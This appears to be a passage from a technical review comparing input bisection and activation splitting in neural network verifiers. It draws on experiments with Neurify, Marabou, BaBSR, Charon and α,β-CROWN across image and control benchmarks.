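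Wang and colleagues also measured what splitting adds to the relaxation, on a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs. They ran 100 images per radius, first with the relaxation alone and then with activation splitting as well:

| Radius in grey levels | Settled by the relaxation alone | Settled with splitting | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
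| 3 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 82 | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 42 | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

(The last two columns break down the results with splitting.)

Wang and colleagues report that activation splitting settled 18.88% more cases on average, but the benefit changes with the radius. At radius 5, splitting settled 46 more images, at least 44 of them by proof. From radius 10 upwards, it settled 85 more, 84 of them by finding counterexamples. Splitting therefore extended what Neurify could prove by a few grey levels, and beyond that it mainly helped to find violations. The experiment did not test bisection, so it does not show how many of the 44 proofs bisection would have found.

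### Changing only how Marabou divides a query

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of splitting inside a single verifier. Marabou implements the Reluplex algorithm, and their version divides a query into parts and solves them in parallel:

1. Marabou cuts the query into as many parts as there are processor cores, in this case eight.
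2. It tries to solve each part within a time limit.
3. If a part runs out of time, Marabou cuts it into four smaller parts and gives each a limit 1.5 times as long.

Splits can either halve input ranges or fix neuron states, with everything else kept the same. When Marabou splits on neurons, it chooses from the first 5% of unstable neurons, counting from the input side, and selects the one whose interval [l, u] is closest to symmetric around zero. Splitting on this neuron is likely to produce two subproblems of similar difficulty.

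Wu and colleagues ran 300 MNIST queries with a limit of one hour each. Each query asked whether any image in the ball falls into one particular wrong class. They also ran Marabou without dividing the query, on a single core:

| How Marabou divides the query | Cores | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 11 | 140 | 151 |
| By input range | 8 | 19 | 78 | 97 |
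| By neuron | 8 | 22 | 181 | 203 |

Dividing by neuron gave more than twice as many proofs as dividing by input range. Dividing by input range gave far fewer proofs than not dividing at all, even with eight times as many cores. Wu and colleagues explain that the more inputs a network has, the harder it is to make neurons stable by cutting the range of just one input.

The number of cuts is consistent with this explanation. If every part times out twice, the original eight parts become 128, each produced by seven cuts. Cutting seven different pixels narrows a first-layer neuron's interval by less than 0.5% if its weights are equal, so each part is nearly as hard as the original query. The solver must finish all 128 parts to prove the property, but it can find a counterexample by searching only one part that contains it. This may be why dividing by input range found more violations than the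 undivided search.

The solver still splits on neurons within each part, however Marabou made the part. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding input cuts to an activation-splitting verifier, and a verifier that only bisects the input space might do better or worse. The networks were also unusual, with 10 or 20 hidden layers of only 10 or 20 neurons each. Wu and colleagues chose them as a stress test and acknowledge that smaller, shallower networks can recognise digits. The paper lists the radii as 0.004, 0.008, 0.0016 and 0.0032. The last two are probably misprints for 0.016 and 0.032, since the printed values are smaller than one grey level.

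The same pattern appeared on 200 queries about two networks, one with 128 inputs and one with 2,048, that estimate an aircraft's position from a camera image of the taxiway. Marabou solved 175 queries without dividing them, 144 when it divided them by input range, and 181 when it divided them by neuron. Dividing by input range was slightly better on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs.

Testing within one verifier is valuable because comparisons between whole tools depend heavily on the measure used. Wu and colleagues also ran Neurify on the 300 MNIST queries. It solved 180, fewer than Marabou's 203, but spent about 10,800 seconds on the queries it solved, compared with 62,500 for Marabou. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) reports that its verifier was on average 1.4 times as fast as Neurify and 1.85 times as fast as Marabou on MNIST, which also puts Neurify ahead of Marabou on speed.

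### Activation splitting that solved nothing

Bunel and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on which most activation-splitting methods failed completely. The larger one, used earlier to calculate how cutting a pixel affects 4×4 kernels, has 4,804 ReLUs. The smaller one has the same layout with fewer channels and 1,226 ReLUs. Both were trained with robust training, which minimises a bound on the worst error over an L-infinity ball so that a verifier can prove robustness at much larger radii.

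The queries used random test images, with radii from 0.11 to 0.14 on the smaller network (1,200 queries) and from 0.14 to 0.175 on the larger one (1,000 queries). These radii equal 28 to 45 grey levels, larger than any radius in the ReluVal and Neurify tests. Each query covered all nine rival classes.

To save time, Bunel and colleagues first ran every method on the easy queries only, with a limit of 100 seconds. They defined a query as easy if a method called MIPplanet solved it in that time. MIPplanet passes the query to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, as a mixed-integer program, in which a variable that can only be 0 or 1 stands for the state of each unstable neuron. The other methods included one that bisects inputs and five that split on neurons:

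| Method | Splits on | How it chooses | How it bounds each part | Easy queries solved in 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Neurons | Score from one backward pass | Fast methods, plus one linear program for the margin | Most of all methods |
| BaBSB | Inputs | Trial bounds for every possible cut | Linear programs for all neurons and the margin | Some, but far fewer than MIPplanet |
| reluBaB | Neurons | First unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one | Linear programs for all neurons and the margin | None |
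| Neurify | Neurons | Largest gradient | Its linear relaxation, plus a linear program | None |
| Reluplex | Neurons | Most frequent repairs | A relaxation looser than the triangle | None |
| Planet | Neurons | No ranking | Triangles built once for the whole search | None |

Splitting on neurons was therefore not enough to solve even the easy queries. BaBSR differs from the other four activation-splitting methods in how it chooses neurons and how much computation it uses for bounds.

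The choice of neuron matters because splitting many of the neurons in these networks helps very little. reluBaB always starts with the first convolutional layer, which has 784 neurons in the smaller network and 3,136 in the larger one. Each takes input from at most 16 pixels, so a split there removes only one of hundreds of triangle relaxations and has little effect on neurons that take input from other patches. BaBSR postpones splits in this layer.

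The time spent computing bounds limits how many parts a method can examine. A linear program takes 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, so about 590 can be solved in 100 seconds. Recomputing l and u takes two linear programs per neuron, and the layers after the first contain 442 neurons. Even if many of these neurons are stable and the programs for earlier layers are quicker to solve, reluBaB may spend most of its time on a handful of parts. Bunel and colleagues conclude that, when computing resources are limited, a good branching strategy may achieve more than a tighter relaxation.

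BaBSB uses the same computationally intensive bounding as reluBaB, yet it solved some queries. By the paper's description, the two methods differ mainly in how they split, and splitting the input did better here. This is still not a fair test of the two kinds of split, because BaBSB tries all 784 pixels before each split while reluBaB does not compare neurons. Bunel and colleagues also do not report how many of BaBSB's successes were counterexamples or how many needed no split.

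BaBSR's lead over BaBSB is hard to interpret for a similar reason. BaBSR splits on neurons, but it also bounds each part with far less computation. A bisection method with equally fast bounds would have examined many more subboxes in 100 seconds. The earlier calculations suggest that the extra subboxes would seldom have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

Planet and Reluplex use the free linear-programming solver GLPK, while Bunel and colleagues' own methods use Gurobi, which is potentially faster. Neurify failed under much harder conditions than in an earlier test, where it settled 88 of 100 images on a network with the same layout as the larger one. In that test, the radius was 5 grey levels, and Neurify had eight processor cores and a time limit of an hour. Bunel and colleagues gave it one core and 100 seconds, at radii more than five times as large.

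### The full set of queries

Only BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN, which also solves mixed-integer programs in its complete mode, were then tested on all 2,200 queries, with a limit of one hour. None of these methods bisects the input, so the results on the harder queries only compare ways of handling neurons.

On the smaller network, BaBSR was much faster than MIPplanet on the easier queries, but MIPplanet slightly overtook it on the hardest. On the larger network, BaBSR was clearly ahead throughout. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's score becomes unreliable after many splits. This weakness would be less visible on the larger network because its linear programs take longer, which leaves time for at most a tenth as many splits.

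These proofs used few splits. A linear program for the larger network takes more than 2 seconds, so BaBSR can bound fewer than 1,800 parts in an hour, which is too few to complete ten levels of splitting. Ten cuts of different pixels would narrow the intervals of the first-layer neurons by only about 0.6% on average. BaBSR could still prove many of the properties, partly because robust training had already made the relaxation tight. Ordinarily trained networks may need far more splits.

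Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, took these results to show that input splitting works better only on small networks with few inputs, and left input splitting out of their experiments. BaBSR's results support this reading, but four other activation-splitting methods solved fewer of the easy queries than BaBSB did. Lu and Kumar's experiments give cleaner evidence that the choice of neuron matters. They trained a second neural network to choose the splits and kept the bounding method unchanged. On convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the number of parts compared with BaBSR.

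### From 5 to 784 inputs

All these experiments on MNIST use 784 inputs. Bunel and colleagues varied the number of inputs in a separate test called PCAMNIST. They used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a list of coordinates, ordered by how much each one varies across the data. They then trained networks to tell whether a digit is odd or even, using the first k coordinates as inputs, with k set to 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 or 784.

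The property limits how far the score for "odd" can exceed the score for "even". Changing this limit changes the margin without retraining the network. Bunel and colleagues started from a base case with 10 inputs, four layers of 25 neurons and a margin of 1,000, and changed one quantity at a time. This gave 27 test cases, which they call networks, although some differ only in the margin.

Almost every method, including those that split on neurons, took longer as the number of inputs grew. More neurons per layer and smaller margins also made the queries harder. Because the trends were so similar across methods, Bunel and colleagues suggest that the hard properties are intrinsically hard, not just hard for a particular solver.

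In the running example, activation splitting needed two parts for any number of inputs because the two neurons and the relaxation gap stay the same as inputs are added. In PCAMNIST, by contrast, each input size has its own trained network, and test accuracy rises from 87.3% with 5 inputs to 98.6% with 784. More inputs can also widen the range of each neuron's input, which may leave more neurons unstable.

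Some of the slowdown could come from the number of activation patterns. A first layer of 25 neurons divides the input space into at most 68,406 regions with 5 inputs, and at most 2^25, or about 34 million, with 25 inputs. Adding more inputs does not raise this maximum, so any slowdown between 25 and 784 inputs must have another cause, such as more unstable neurons or larger linear programs.

Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from so few networks. Only six test cases vary the number of inputs, with one network for each size, so a single network that happens to be hard could change the trend. The test also does not show that bisection slows down more than activation splitting as the number of inputs grows. Measuring that would require adding inputs while keeping the number of unstable neurons and the relaxation gap fixed, as the running example does.

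## Evidence from CIFAR-10 and from current verifiers

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, about four times as many as an MNIST image, so by the earlier calculations bisection should do even worse on it. Few published experiments test this directly by running the same verifier on CIFAR-10 with each kind of split and keeping everything else the same.

Papers that rule out bisection for images tend to rely on older results. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* considers only activation splitting and cites Bunel and colleagues for the claim that it is far more efficient than input splitting. Lu and Kumar cite the same work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes that input splitting does not scale to images with thousands of pixels. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues,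 2026) describes branch and bound for ReLU networks simply as repeated case splits on neurons' states.

Bunel and colleagues ran their image experiments on MNIST. The single-verifier test closest to CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs is Wu and colleagues' experiment with Marabou on two taxiway networks, the larger of which has 2,048 inputs. Splitting by input range also did worse there, but the published totals combine the two networks.

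### Charon, a verifier that splits only the input region

The main evidence on the other side comes from Charon, which Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Charon solved 2.6 times as many queries as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Reluplex splits on activations, while Charon works on the input region:

1. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that lowers the margin while keeping it inside the region.
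2. If the search fails, Charon chooses a relaxation and tries to prove the property.
3. If the proof fails, it cuts the range of one input, either the one with the widest range or the one with the most influence by ReluVal's score. The cut can lie anywhere between the middle of the box and the image with the lowest margin found in step 1.
4. It repeats the process on both parts.

A learned policy makes the choices in steps 2 and 3. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues trained it on 12 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, and then used it on images.

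The test set had 602 queries on seven networks. Six were fully connected, with 3-, 6- and 9-layer versions for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their hidden layers had 100 neurons each, except in the 9-layer MNIST network, which had 200 per layer. The seventh network was convolutional, and ReluVal and Reluplex could not handle it, so the comparison with them covers 585 queries. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time, totaled across all threads.

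These results show that a verifier can be useful on CIFAR-10 networks without splitting on activations in its main loop. They are much weaker evidence that input splitting works with thousands of free pixels, for several reasons.

Reluplex was a weak baseline. Charon solved at most all 585 queries, which means Reluplex solved at most 35. ReluVal, which bisects inputs as Charon does, solved about 6.4 times as many as Reluplex. Reluplex had also done far worse than BaBSR on MNIST, although both split on activations.

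Many of Charon's successes were counterexamples. It found 123, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none. Charon's gradient search contributed at least as much to this result as its splitting did. On the queries where the property holds, ReluVal solved 35% to 70% as many as Charon, so Charon's advantage in proofs was smaller than the factor of 2.6 suggests.

**Most of Charon's proofs probably needed no split.** Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues also ran their own implementation of AI², an earlier verifier that bounds the whole region in one pass and cannot find counterexamples. Charon solved 84.7% more queries than AI² did with plain zonotopes, so AI² proved 54% as many queries as Charon solved. With 602 queries in total, Charon solved at most 276 more than AI². At least 123 of Charon's successes were counterexamples, so it proved at most about 153 more queries than AI² did.

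**Some of the bounding passes may have split on neurons.** Charon's policy can choose a relaxation that keeps several zonotopes at once. When a neuron is unstable, this relaxation can divide a zonotope by the sign of the neuron's input and carry both pieces forward. This is a limited form of activation splitting inside step 2. The published totals combine proofs that used it with those that did not.

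**The queries freed only pixels at or above a brightness threshold.** In these "brightening attacks", each such pixel may take any value from its original one up to 1, and the rest stay fixed. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the number of free pixels. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so far fewer than its 784 pixels could be free. The ranges are also uneven, since a pixel that starts at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. Each free pixel still varies independently, unlike in a query with a single brightness setting for the whole image. If only 20 pixels were free, with equal weights and ranges, one cut would narrow a first-layer neuron's interval by 2.5%, compared with 0.016% when all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image vary.

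### How the competition entrants split

The annual verification competition shows which methods developers choose to solve as many queries as possible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum was 1,600. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, NeuralSAT 1,430.2, PyRAT 1,228.4 and CORA 987.2. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound.

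Thirteen tools took part in 2026. This table combines the places from both years with what the developers have published about how their tools split:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | What it splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Inputs on some benchmarks, activations on others |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Not specified |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Inputs for smaller networks and problems, neurons for larger ReLU networks |
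| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Neurons, with conflict analysis |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | Inputs and neurons together |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | Nothing |
| Agate | – | 13 | Inputs only |

The developers' descriptions in the two competition reports do not list a setting for each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues, whose method is part of α,β-CROWN, report many of that tool's settings in their experiments. They use input splitting on ACAS Xu, which has 5 inputs; on lsnc, a set of control problems with 6 inputs; and on nn4sys, a set of networks for database and video-streaming systems with 1 to 308 inputs. They use activation splitting on the image benchmarks. PyRAT follows a similar rule, and when it splits on inputs, it can use the ReCIPH heuristic to choose among them.

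CORA is a partial exception. It entered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks in both years while splitting on inputs and neurons together, so input splitting is still used in image verification. But we cannot tell from its scores how much the input splitting contributed.

A tool's overall place depends on much more than how it splits, so Agate's last place is weak evidence about bisection. Agate uses plain interval arithmetic, the loosest of the common bounding methods. Ladner and colleagues report that a late bug also made its counterexamples invalid, which contributed to the poor result. SuperSimple came ninth without splitting. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It entered all of the benchmarks and finished ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier that entered about half of them.

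### Clip-and-Verify with input splitting

Zhou and colleagues' method, Clip-and-Verify, works with both kinds of split, and they report how many subproblems each needed.

With input splitting, the method takes its linear constraint from the bound on the margin, A·x + c. If this bound is negative somewhere in a subbox, the property is still proved wherever the bound is positive, so only the rest of the subbox needs more work. "Relaxed clipping" replaces the subbox with the smallest box that contains this remaining part.

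How far this shrinks the box depends on the number of inputs. Let the minimum of A·x + c over the box be −r, where r is the amount by which the bound falls short of zero. Moving input i away from its value at the worst corner raises the function by |Aᵢ| per unit, so the unproved part extends at most r/|Aᵢ| from that corner in this direction. If the input's range has width 2ε, clipping narrows it only when

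r < 2ε|Aᵢ|.

For example, the bound x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 4, with every input between −1 and 1, has a minimum of −1, so r = 1. In the unproved part, the five inputs add up to −4 or less, so none of them can exceed 0. Clipping halves all five ranges at once and leaves one box, whereas halving each range by bisection would produce 32.

If all d coefficients have the same size, 2ε|Aᵢ| is 1/d of the distance between the function's lowest and highest values. Clipping can narrow a range only if the shortfall r is below that fraction of the distance, which is 20% with 5 inputs, 0.13% with 784 and 0.03% with 3,072. Relaxed clipping therefore becomes weak on images for much the same reason as bisection.

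The alternative, "complete clipping", tightens the neurons' bounds directly. It uses the same kind of Lagrange multiplier β that handles activation-split constraints. With a single constraint, the bound is concave and piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where one of the d input coefficients passes through zero. The verifier sorts these points and finds the best β exactly. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On one ACAS Xu query, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.5 seconds for the linear-programming solver Gurobi, and the average error was under 0.001.

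These are the total subproblems for all the properties that α,β-CROWN verified with input splitting:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties verified | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 6 | 40 | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 138 (139 with clipping) | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| nn4sys | 1–308 | 194 | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |

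Without clipping, a single property accounted for about three quarters of the ACAS Xu subproblems. Complete clipping reduced that property's count from 5.5 million to about 112,000. But fewer subproblems did not always save time. On nn4sys, complete clipping raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

The nn4sys result shows that input splitting can work with more than five or six inputs. It does not show that bisection works with 308 inputs in general, because we can't tell from the totals how many splits the queries with the most inputs needed.

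Zhou and colleagues also verified the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a problem with six inputs. α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems. A balanced tree of roughly that size has about 30 levels, enough to halve each of the six input ranges five times.

### Clip-and-Verify with activation splitting

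On image networks, each activation split supplies a constraint, and Zhou and colleagues use complete clipping. Their baseline is β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that builds the multipliers for activation splits into the bounds. The averages below cover only the images that each method verified:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Verified without / with clipping | Average subproblems without / with clipping |
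|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 3,072 | 45.5% / 45.5% | 12,621 / 1,037 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 3,072 | 83.3% / 86.1% | 2,106 / 478 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 3,072 | 59.0% / 61.0% | 150 / 85 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 3,072 | 59.5% / 63.0% | 1,536 / 153 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 9,408 | 67.5% / 70.0% | 831 / 188 |

The vision transformer contains functions other than ReLU, such as softmax. For such functions, the verifier can split a neuron's input range at points other than zero.

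The search trees are small. A balanced tree with 1,536 subproblems has about ten levels, and splitting ten different pixels would narrow a first-layer neuron's interval by only 0.16% on average. Kaulen and colleagues note that the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that CROWN can verify without splitting. With this many subproblems, bisection could probably have proved only queries that the unsplit bound nearly proves. This is an inference from the earlier calculation, because Zhou and colleagues did not run bisection on these images.

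Tightening more neurons reduces the number of subproblems further but can take longer. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues got the shortest times by tightening 20 neurons per layer, chosen with a version of the BaBSR score. Each query then took an average of 24.3 seconds and 640 subproblems. Tightening all unstable neurons reduced the count to 521 but raised the time to 36.5 seconds.

Activation splitting still leaves many image queries unsolved. The best result on CIFAR-100 came from combining clipping with BICCOS, which derives extra constraints from the search itself. This combination verified 131 of the 200 queries, of which at most 168 could be verified.

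The subproblem counts for input splitting cannot be compared with those for activation splitting, because they are totals over a benchmark rather than averages per image. The networks, properties and graphics processors also differ. The millions of subproblems on lsnc and the few hundred on CIFAR-10 therefore do not show which split would be better on either benchmark.

### Why the contests are indirect evidence

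Contests on image benchmarks mostly compare activation-splitting tools with one another. On oval22, a set of 30 robustness queries on CIFAR-10 networks, the results collected by Zhou and colleagues show that nnenum verified 3 properties, Venus2 17, Marabou 19, β-CROWN 20, and Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS 27. Some of these figures come from earlier competitions on other hardware. The spread shows how much relaxations, neuron selection and computing power matter even among tools that split on activations. None of the listed results comes from pure bisection, and if a bisection method scored similarly, any of these factors could be the reason.

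Research on splitting has also moved on to making activation splitting faster. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* lists several rules for choosing the next neuron to split, including BaBSR, DeepSplit and FSB. It adopts DeepSplit and studies the order in which a verifier should visit the subproblems. Improving the rule or the order speeds up activation splitting but doesn't test it against bisection.

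The developers' choices are still some evidence against bisection on images. The α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams have implemented both kinds of split and gain points for every query they solve, so they have a reason to use bisection on images if it works better. Both teams use activation splitting on large ReLU networks instead. They may have tested bisection and not published the result, or they may have relied on the same MNIST experiments as everyone else.

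α,β-CROWN would be a good tool for a direct test, because it can use the same bounding method with either kind of split. Researchers could run it on the CIFAR-10 residual networks with each kind in turn, keeping the hardware, time limit and counterexample search the same, and count only the proofs that needed at least one split.

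## When the number of pixels does not decide the outcome

An image query can involve thousands of pixels but only one free parameter. When a verifier checks whether a network still works as a whole photograph gets brighter or darker, a single number determines every pixel, and the verifier can bisect that number's range. The earlier calculations don't apply to such a query because they assume that pixels vary independently, as the free pixels did in Charon's brightening queries. Conversely, bisection does worse than activation splitting on some networks with only 5 to 25 inputs.

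### One number that moves every pixel

Wang and colleagues used Neurify to test brightness and contrast changes on DAVE, a convolutional network that steers a car. DAVE takes colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 30,000 inputs, and has 10,276 ReLU neurons. Neurify normally splits on neurons, but for these two changes it bisects all the pixels at once.

Suppose a brightness change adds the same number t to every pixel, with t between −ε and ε. The first bisection separates the darker images from the brighter ones. After k rounds there are at most 2^k parts, and each covers 2^(−k) of the original range of t. If t runs from −70 to 70, seven rounds give 128 parts about 1.1 units wide. The number of pixels doesn't affect this width. If the pixels varied independently, seven cuts would leave at least 29,993 of the 30,000 pixels with their full range.

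The formula Wang and colleagues published for this method is correct only when all pixels shift by the same amount. It replaces the box from x − ε to x + ε with two smaller boxes, from x − ε to x and from x to x + ε. Neither box contains an image with one brighter pixel and one darker pixel. A shared shift never produces such an image, so in that case the two boxes cover every image in the query.

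In the running example, a shared shift sets all 784 inputs to the same value t, so their mean s also equals t. Splitting the range of t at zero makes both neurons stable in both halves and finishes the proof with two parts, compared with at least 2^262 for independent inputs. The proof would succeed even if zero fell inside one of the halves, because the triangle's largest gap on an interval of length 1 is at most 0.25 and the property only requires a gap below 0.4.

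### Keeping the pixels tied together

Splitting the shared parameter is only half of the method. The bounds must also take into account that the pixels move together. If the verifier has a linear lower bound A·x + c on the margin, then substituting x₀ + t for the pixels turns it into a function of t alone, with slope ΣAᵢ. Its minimum is

A·x₀ + c − ε|ΣAᵢ|.

A verifier that puts a separate interval around each pixel has to subtract εΣ|Aᵢ| instead. The bound is still sound, but it also covers images in which some pixels get brighter while others get darker.

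The difference can be large. For example, a uniform brightness change does not affect the input to a first-layer neuron with 392 weights of 1/784 and 392 weights of −1/784, yet separate pixel intervals let that input move by up to ε in either direction. With 784 weights of equal size and random signs, separate intervals typically make the neuron's range about 28 times too wide. The verifier would need about five more rounds of bisection to compensate, which multiplies the number of parts by up to 32. The number of pixels therefore still matters, but much less than when the pixels vary independently.

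A simple way to preserve the dependence between pixels is to map t to the pixels with a linear layer in front of the network. The verifier can bound this layer exactly and then bisect t as usual. This also works for contrast, where one factor multiplies every pixel.

If the pixels depend linearly on p free parameters, so does the input to every first-layer neuron, and the earlier formula holds with p in place of d. Halving the range of one parameter then narrows a first-layer neuron's interval by 1/(2p) of its width on average.

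### How far Neurify got on the driving network

Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on 10 random images with a limit of one hour. They counted the network as safe if its steering angle stayed within 30 degrees of the original. In the contrast tests, the factor varied between 1 and the value shown:

| Change | Strength | Proved safe | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
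| Brightness | ±70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness | ±80 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Brightness | ±90 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Brightness | ±100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contrast | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When each pixel could change independently, Neurify proved 5 of 10 images safe at radius 1 and none at radius 5, and it found violations for all 10 at radius 10. It proved all 10 safe for uniform brightness changes of up to 10. Part of this difference comes from the property being checked rather than the splitting. Uniformly brightened images form a line through the L-infinity ball, and the network can be safe along that line but fail elsewhere in the ball.

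The timeouts show that a query with one free parameter can still be hard. One possible cause is that the printed formula treats each part as a box of independent pixels. If Neurify bounded the parts that way, splitting a brightness range of ±70 into boxes with a radius of about 0.5 would take seven rounds, and each box would still be a hard query. Depth is another possible cause, since Froese and colleagues proved that verification with a single input is NP-hard if the network can have any number of layers.

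### Rotations and moving objects

Brightness is an easy case because every pixel is a linear function of t. Under a rotation, each pixel's value follows a curve with kinks as the angle changes. To compute the value at a given angle, the verifier traces the pixel back to its position in the original image and interpolates between the four nearest pixels. It must then bound the curve with linear functions of the angle.

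Splitting the range of angles makes the curves straighter and the neurons' intervals narrower. It also solves a problem that splitting on neurons cannot. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) points out that the smallest convex set containing all the rotated images can also contain images of a different class. The set includes the average of any two rotated images, which is usually not a rotated image itself. If the network assigns such an image to another class, the image is a true counterexample to the relaxed query, and splitting on neurons will not remove it. The paper therefore calls splitting the parameters essential for large ranges.

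Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report results for this kind of splitting in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. They bound each pixel from below by the larger of two linear functions of the parameters and from above by the smaller of two others. They fit these bounds to sampled parameter values, then shift them so that they hold for every parameter value in the range. The size of the shift is an upper limit on how far the pixel value can cross the fitted bound, which they find with a separate branch-and-bound search over the parameters.

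Batten and colleagues divided a 30-degree rotation of MNIST digits into ten queries of 3 degrees each. The verifier Venus certified 92.9% of the images with the two-piece bounds and 90.8% with one linear function on each side. DeepG, an earlier method that used the same ten queries, certified 87.8%. For CIFAR-10, they combined a rotation of 2 degrees with a shear of 2% and halved both ranges, which gave four queries. Venus certified 66.0% with the two-piece bounds and 65.0% with the linear ones, while DeepG certified 54.2%. They attribute much of the improvement over DeepG to the tighter verifier.

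Four queries were enough to cover all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image here, but the number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of free parameters. Splitting a rotation, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift into ten pieces each produces 1,000 queries. Batten and colleagues call splitting "extremely expensive" because every query needs its own verifier run and pixel bounds, so they concentrated on proofs without it. On a different convolutional MNIST network, their method certified 48% of 50 images for a 10-degree rotation in a single query, compared with 20% when pixel values were bounded by one linear function on each side.

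Moving objects also change many pixels through a few parameters. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so an L-infinity ball containing all the resulting images would be too large to be useful. They instead divide the scene into objects. In one of their examples, an image of Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms, depends on two joint angles, which might range from 45 to 50 degrees for one arm and 10 to 13 for the other. Their method bounds every pixel by linear functions of the parameters that move the objects, combines the objects into one image, and passes these bounds to the network that controls the robot.

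### Five inputs: the ACAS Xu comparison

Bunel and colleagues found that bisection does well on the ACAS Xu networks. BaBSB, which tries every possible input cut before choosing one, solved 185 of 188 properties (98.40%) within an hour. Reluplex, which splits on neurons, solved 149 (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB took about a hundredth of the time to solve as many properties as Reluplex did.

Most of this lead probably doesn't come from splitting inputs instead of neurons. Bunel and colleagues also tested BaB, which halves the widest input range, and reluBaB, which splits on neurons but uses the same linear programs for its bounds. The two performed about equally well.

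Better bounds made a large difference. Planet and reluBaB both split on neurons, but only reluBaB rebuilds its triangles after each split. reluBaB solved significantly more properties than Planet, even though it took 1.69 seconds per part on a sample of 20 properties and Planet took 0.0015 seconds. The choice of which input to split also mattered. BaBSB differs from BaB only in that choice, and Bunel and colleagues attribute a significant part of the performance gap to it.

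Neurify's results also show that activation splitting can work well with five inputs. Neurify was faster than ReluVal on 14 of 15 ACAS Xu properties, and about 20 times as fast on average. But it also has a tighter relaxation, so its speed doesn't show which split is better.

On CollisionDetection, another set of problems with few inputs, bisection was faster than ReLU splitting when both used the same bounding method. The network has six inputs and predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most methods, including BaB, solved nearly all of the 500 properties within about ten seconds, but reluBaB was much slower.

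### Few inputs and correlated neurons

The TwinStream networks have only 5, 10 or 25 inputs, yet BaB and BaBSB did worse on them than every other method. Like the running example, each network contains two identical copies whose outputs cancel out. Bunel and colleagues generated 81 such networks with random weights, varying the number of inputs, layers and neurons, and the size of the constant added to the output.

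Every neuron in one copy therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same input, but a verifier that relaxes neurons separately cannot use this. Input bisection can only narrow the intervals of both neurons until the possible difference between them is smaller than the constant.

This can take many cuts even with few inputs. Suppose the constant in the running example is 0.1 instead of 0.4, so that the relaxation gap has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.1. By the same reasoning as before, no subbox closes until the number of cuts exceeds 8d/9:

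| Inputs | Earliest depth at which a subbox closes | Subboxes needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 512 |
| 25 | 23 | 8.4 million |

Splitting on the subtracted neuron still takes two parts in every row. On the ACAS Xu networks, BaB took about two seconds per part, a rate that would allow about 3,600 parts in the two-hour limit. The TwinStream networks are smaller and probably faster to bound, but 8.4 million parts would still take far longer than two hours.

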